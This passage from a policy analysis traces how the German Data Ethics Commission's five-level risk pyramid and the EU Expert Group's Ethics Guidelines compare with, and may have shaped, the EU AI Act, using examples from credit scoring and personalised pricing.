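| Outside control | Possibly a licence or prior check; at Level 4, possibly a live interface for the authority | Whether others can audit the system |
| Mistakes | Accept liability at least as great as for an employee's mistake | Whether applicants have a way to seek redress |

Both groups noticed the same problems, and the topics match almost line by line. They differ most in the last two rows, where the Opinion involves someone outside the bank who can force it to act. Liability is also the one rule that the panel itself illustrated with a bank's credit checks. If a clerk confuses two customers with the same name and the bank owes one of them damages, it should owe no less when software makes the same error.

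At Level 4 the bank might have to publish the weight of each factor in its score, which competitors could copy and applicants could exploit. Bitkom reasonably asked who would receive such disclosures and how the law would protect trade secrets.

### Bitkom and the drinks machine

Bitkom welcomed much of the Opinion's advice on data, but thought its approach to algorithms would lead to overregulation and pointless bureaucracy. It argued that Germany would not build trust in digital technology by treating even the algorithm in a drinks machine as potentially harmful. It added that washing machines would no longer count as free of risk and would therefore need regulation.

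The text of the Opinion contradicts this. The Data Ethics Commission considered it unnecessary to impose requirements on Level 1 systems, such as a drinks machine, beyond those that apply to products without algorithms. Level 1 is even broader in the German text, which includes systems with *geringem* (low) potential for harm, where the English translation has "negligible". Bitkom quoted this passage in full and approved of the large unregulated area. It also complained that the commission seemed to ignore how likely a harm is, although likelihood is half of the commission's test.

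Its better argument is that if a drinks machine illustrates what is safe, a company may wonder whether anything more dangerous needs supervision. The Level 2 example makes this worry more reasonable, because countless online shops adjust prices to demand, and each would have to label its system and publish a risk assessment. Bitkom pointed out that such assessments cost small firms and startups relatively more, and add little where a method is already well established. The charge of overregulation has some force here. The panel said that regulation at Level 2 should follow need, but its firm demand for a risk assessment from every operator at that level leaves little room for this.

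Bitkom also found the levels hard to tell apart, especially the third and fourth. In German, the potential for harm is *deutlich* (roughly "clear") at level 3 and *erheblich* ("considerable") at level 4, and companies could dispute the difference. Level 3 also covers "regular" harm, which refers to frequency, so a system that often does slight damage could share a level with one that occasionally does much more.

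Better adjectives would not entirely solve this, because some harms have no common measure. A pricing error that overcharges 50,000 customers by €10 each causes a loss of €500,000, which anyone can compare with another financial loss. But no calculation shows whether that loss is worse than revealing twenty employees' pregnancies to their employer. The Data Ethics Commission acknowledged that some harm is hard to express in money, yet wanted a universal model that would place every system on one scale.

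This difficulty is serious but probably not fatal. Courts often weigh privacy against money or safety without a formula, and lawmakers could assign common uses to levels by name. The sector-specific laws would also help, since comparing two medical systems is easier than comparing a medical system with a web shop. A good deal of political judgment would remain, which the panel rather plays down when it talks of uniform criteria.

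Several of Bitkom's practical questions also remain relevant. It asked whether companies would classify their own systems or an authority would classify them in advance, and how a licence could cover software that keeps changing. It also wanted regulators to compare an algorithm with the human decision it replaces. A scoring system with some bias may still treat applicants more fairly than the loan officers it replaced.

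As an alternative, the industry association Bitkom suggested three tiers. The law would expressly permit generally uncritical uses and prohibit generally critical ones, preferably with a date for reviewing the ban. It would allow everything in between if the company took adequate technical and organisational precautions, and uses covered by an industry code of conduct would count as uncritical. This is simpler than the commission's scheme, but someone still has to decide which uses are critical, and the consequences are harsher. For example, a credit-scoring system that the commission wanted licensed and supervised could be banned under Bitkom's proposal.

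## How much of each report reached EU law?

The Expert Group's Ethics Guidelines are easy to trace in EU law. The European Commission used them in its 2020 White Paper, and legislators named them in the AI Act. The Data Ethics Commission's Opinion is harder to trace. The European Commission mentioned it in the White Paper, and the Act resembles it in outline, but that resemblance could have other causes. Two detailed comparisons exist, by a leader of the Data Ethics Commission and by an organisation that had a seat on it.

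### The White Paper of February 2020

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published four months after the Opinion, concluded that a new law on AI "may be needed". It listed the Expert Group's seven requirements and explained why some might have to become binding. Feedback from the pilot of the assessment list had shown that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. The voluntary pilot had helped to identify a gap in the law, which partly answers the charge of ethics-washing.

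The European Commission then sketched duties for high-risk AI, "taking into account" the Ethics Guidelines. These covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Some of its examples of oversight recall the Expert Group's human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop approaches. For instance, only a person could refuse someone social security benefits, but an AI system could refuse a credit card application if a person could review the refusal afterwards. None of the duties matched the Expert Group's requirement on society and the environment.

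The European Commission cited the Opinion in a passage on the lack of a common European framework. It described the Opinion as calling for five levels of regulation, from none for the most innocuous AI systems to a complete ban for the most dangerous. It also mentioned Denmark's prototype data ethics seal and Malta's voluntary certification system, and warned that the internal market could fragment without an EU-wide approach. This was an odd use of the Opinion, since the Data Ethics Commission had itself asked for an EU regulation. The passage shows that the drafters knew about the five levels, but not that they wanted to copy them.

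The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence proposed only two categories, high-risk and everything else. An AI application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its use involved significant risks. Healthcare might be a listed sector, but a hospital's appointment software would not qualify, because a fault in it would rarely do serious harm. AI used for recruitment or remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) would always be high-risk.

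The German consumer federation vzbv objected in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that this scheme was "binary", and asked for graded levels in every sector. It also wanted the law to consider harm to groups. For example, if an online shop charged single parents slightly more, each might lose very little, but single parents as a whole could lose a lot. Vzbv had held a seat on the Data Ethics Commission and cited the Opinion in its reply.

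The German government also asked for somewhat finer grading, according to vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2021), a later review of what became of the Opinion. But the government was as cautious as the European Commission about binding transparency rules, and it did not push for published risk assessments.

Christiane Wendehorst, the Data Ethics Commission's co-spokesperson, joined three other legal experts in a separate reply. In *Response to the public consultation on the White Paper*, Schneider, Clément and colleagues doubted that a list of sectors would work. They separated "physical" risks, such as a crash caused by a self-driving car, from "social" ones, such as discrimination, manipulation or personalised pricing. They argued that updates to existing safety and liability law could deal with most physical risks, so a new AI law should concentrate on the social ones. They also called the Expert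 Group's requirements a very good starting point, but found some of them imprecise, overlapping or in conflict with each other, which they considered acceptable in an ethics paper but not in a law.

### The proposal of April 2021

Fourteen months after the White Paper, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which replaced the two categories with four. The proposal would ban a few practices, regulate high-risk systems closely, require disclosure for some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and leave the rest alone. The European Commission said in the explanatory memorandum that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the Ethics Guidelines.

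The University of Vienna lists the Opinion among the sources the European Commission relied on in drafting the proposal. This is the most direct claim of influence, but it comes from a notice about a talk by Wendehorst, who teaches there, and the notice doesn't specify what the drafters took from the Opinion.

Wendehorst herself was more guarded. In her slides on the proposal, Wendehorst, in *The Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave a "largely positive" first reaction and credited the European Commission with taking up many of the panel's points, including the risk-based approach, a broad notion of AI and supervision by sectoral authorities. But she warned that a similar pyramid "with similar colours" should not distract from very important differences:

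- The Data Ethics Commission wanted general criteria that would apply to any algorithmic system. The European Commission listed high-risk uses area by area, so a harmful use that was missing from the list would escape the main duties.
- For most listed uses, the provider (the company that develops the system) would carry out the conformity assessment itself. Wendehorst found a mandatory outside check only for biometric techniques, under certain conditions, and for products that already needed one.
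- The provider would have to explain the system to the business using it, but nobody would have to explain a decision to the person affected. That person would also get no individual rights to enforce.

She also questioned the bans. They covered manipulation only if it caused physical or psychological harm, which left out harm to people's finances or their votes. The ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, although a powerful online platform could do much the same.

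Vzbv was harsher in its October 2021 review. It found that the proposal fell clearly short of the recommendations it had checked, with too few bans and too few uses listed as high-risk. The proposal largely omitted financial harm to consumers, so an insurer's AI "lie detector", for example, would avoid the strict rules. Vzbv welcomed the duties on data quality and documentation, but noted that providers would only have to inform authorities and business users about a system's limits, whereas the Data Ethics Commission had wanted a published risk assessment. It suspected that industry had put heavy pressure on Brussels and Berlin, but offered little evidence.

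Neither reviewer was neutral, and a law can differ from the Opinion without being worse. But Wendehorst's caution makes her more credible on influence. As a co-author of the Opinion, she had every reason to see her own work in the new law, yet she spent much of her talk on what was missing.

### What the Act took from the Expert Group

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to the Ethics Guidelines by name. *Recital 27* cites the seven "non-binding" principles that the Expert Group developed. *Recital 7*, as reproduced by DATUREX, adds that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recitals explain a law's purpose and can help courts interpret it, but they don't impose duties. Article 95 also refers to the EU's ethics guidelines, as material for voluntary codes of conduct for companies.

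The more important trace is in the high-risk rules, which don't mention the Expert Group but cover many of the same topics. They make human oversight, robustness, data governance, transparency and record-keeping legal duties. The bank in the earlier example could lawfully ignore a warning that nobody was supervising its loan decisions. Once the rules apply, it will need trained people to oversee the system and may be fined if it has none.

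The Act covers two of the seven requirements less fully than the others. Providers must look for bias in their data, but the Act has no general rule that a system's results must be fair. The Act mostly leaves environmental goals to the voluntary codes.

The Act also settles most of the issues in the red-lines dispute. It bans certain kinds of social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, which comes close to the one clear ban in the Policy Recommendations. It requires AI systems to disclose that they are not human, unless this is obvious, and restricts live facial recognition by the police in public places. It does not cover autonomous weapons, and neither did the White Paper.

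Smuha observed in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Her earlier argument that the Ethics Guidelines would not replace legislation has held up well.

### What the Act took from the Opinion

The Act does not name the Data Ethics Commission, so any influence has to show in the content.

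| Proposal in the Opinion | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Cover all algorithmic systems | Covers only AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output |
| Ban systems with an untenable potential for harm | Article 5 bans listed practices |
| Published risk assessment from Level 2 | Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights and notify an authority; no general duty to publish |
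| Explanation of individual decisions in some cases | Article 86 grants one for most listed high-risk uses |
| Approval before use, such as a licence, from Level 3 | Usually the provider's own check |
| Live interface for the authority at Level 4 | None; authorities rely on documents, logs and inspections |
| Lawsuits by competitors and consumer associations | Consumer associations can bring collective actions |

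Parliament and Council closed several gaps that Wendehorst had found in 2021. They extended the ban on social scoring to companies, and the ban on exploiting vulnerable people now covers "significant harm" of any kind. The high-risk list now includes emotion recognition, whose absence she had questioned. Anyone can complain to the supervisory authority about a suspected breach.

The new right to an explanation may be the closest match to the Opinion. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, if they significantly affect someone. A lender therefore has to explain a refusal even when a loan officer made the decision by following a score. This closes part of the gap that the Data Ethics Commission saw in Article 22 of the GDPR.

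The Act moved away from the Opinion on scope. Wendehorst had called the proposal's definition of AI "extremely broad and flexible", but the adopted version requires a system to infer. In the earlier example, it covers the lender that trains a model on past loans, but probably not the one that uses a fixed table of points written by its own staff. Some software that doesn't learn still counts as AI, including expert systems, which reason from rules people have written.

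Outside checks also remain rare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists only two groups of systems that independent assessment bodies can specialise in, regulated products and biometrics, and credit-scoring systems are in neither group.

The Data Ethics Commission also asked lawmakers for a common method of judging criticality. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), Gasiola, Cen and Zufall found no specific method for calculating risk in either the 2021 impact assessment or the European Commission's later guidance. Companies can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if they judge that it poses no significant risk. The researchers warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a company adjusts its assessment to avoid the stricter rules.

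### Loans and personalised prices under the Act

Credit scoring is on the high-risk list in Annex III of the AI Act, except for systems that detect fraud. A bank can't use the exemption for low-risk cases, because a credit score is a profile of a person and the Act always treats profiling in a listed area as high-risk. The provider must manage risks, check its data and document the system. The bank must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation. Credit scoring would belong at Level 3 or 4 under the Opinion's criteria. The Act's duties are closer to Level 2, except that the Act doesn't require a published risk assessment and has stricter technical requirements.

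Most personalised pricing falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Annex III covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not car insurance, so it excludes the telematics tariffs that the Data Ethics Commission discussed. Online shops that set a different price for each customer have no high-risk duties either. The Act's bans could apply to a pricing system that exploited someone's poverty or disability and caused significant harm, but not to one that added a few euros to the price of shoes. Separate EU consumer law requires online traders to tell customers when software has personalised a price, but they need not assess the risks or explain how the price was set.

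### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the parts of the Act that matter most to this comparison. The table combines the dates in those amendments with those in *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
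| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that creates sexual images of children, or of other people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

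The high-risk rules were due to apply to credit scoring in August 2026 but were delayed by sixteen months, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules take effect will be exempt unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. This covers, for example, a scoring system that a bank starts using before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

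Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, is outside the postponed chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk is inside that chapter, so a rejected applicant may find it hard to rely on the right before December 2027.

Critics regret the delay for different reasons. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. She thinks the Act's rules for high-risk systems demand too much, whereas Vzbv complained in 2021 that the same rules covered too little.

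### Where did the risk-based design come from?

The idea of matching rules to risk is much older than either panel. Gasiola and colleagues trace it in EU law to controls on environmental, health and safety hazards. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The Data Ethics Commission defined criticality in much the same way, but the GDPR and EU product law also define risk like this. The shared definition is therefore weak evidence of influence.

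Product safety law is the clearest source of the Act's mechanisms, including conformity assessments, technical standards and market surveillance authorities. Stockreiter (2025) interviewed 16 officials, experts and civil society representatives for *The "Governance Turn" in EU Digital Policy*, and argues that the Act depends heavily on internal market law and is poorly equipped to deal with ethical and social harm. The Act's roots in product safety law also help explain why providers usually check their own systems, as manufacturers of many ordinary products do. The licensing that the Data Ethics Commission proposed is closer to how states treat medicines.

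The Policy Recommendations are another possible source of the risk-based approach in EU law. They came from the European Commission's own advisory body and called for risk-based rules before the Opinion did, but they didn't include a scale of risk levels.

That leaves the pyramid, with a ban at the top and no new duties at the bottom, as the best candidate for a German contribution. The European Commission knew of the pyramid's five levels in February 2020 but chose only two for its own scheme. It moved to four after a consultation in which the German government and vzbv both asked for finer grading, and the Opinion probably shaped both replies. German influence is therefore plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Drafters who already wanted to ban some uses and require disclosure for others could have arrived at four levels without it.
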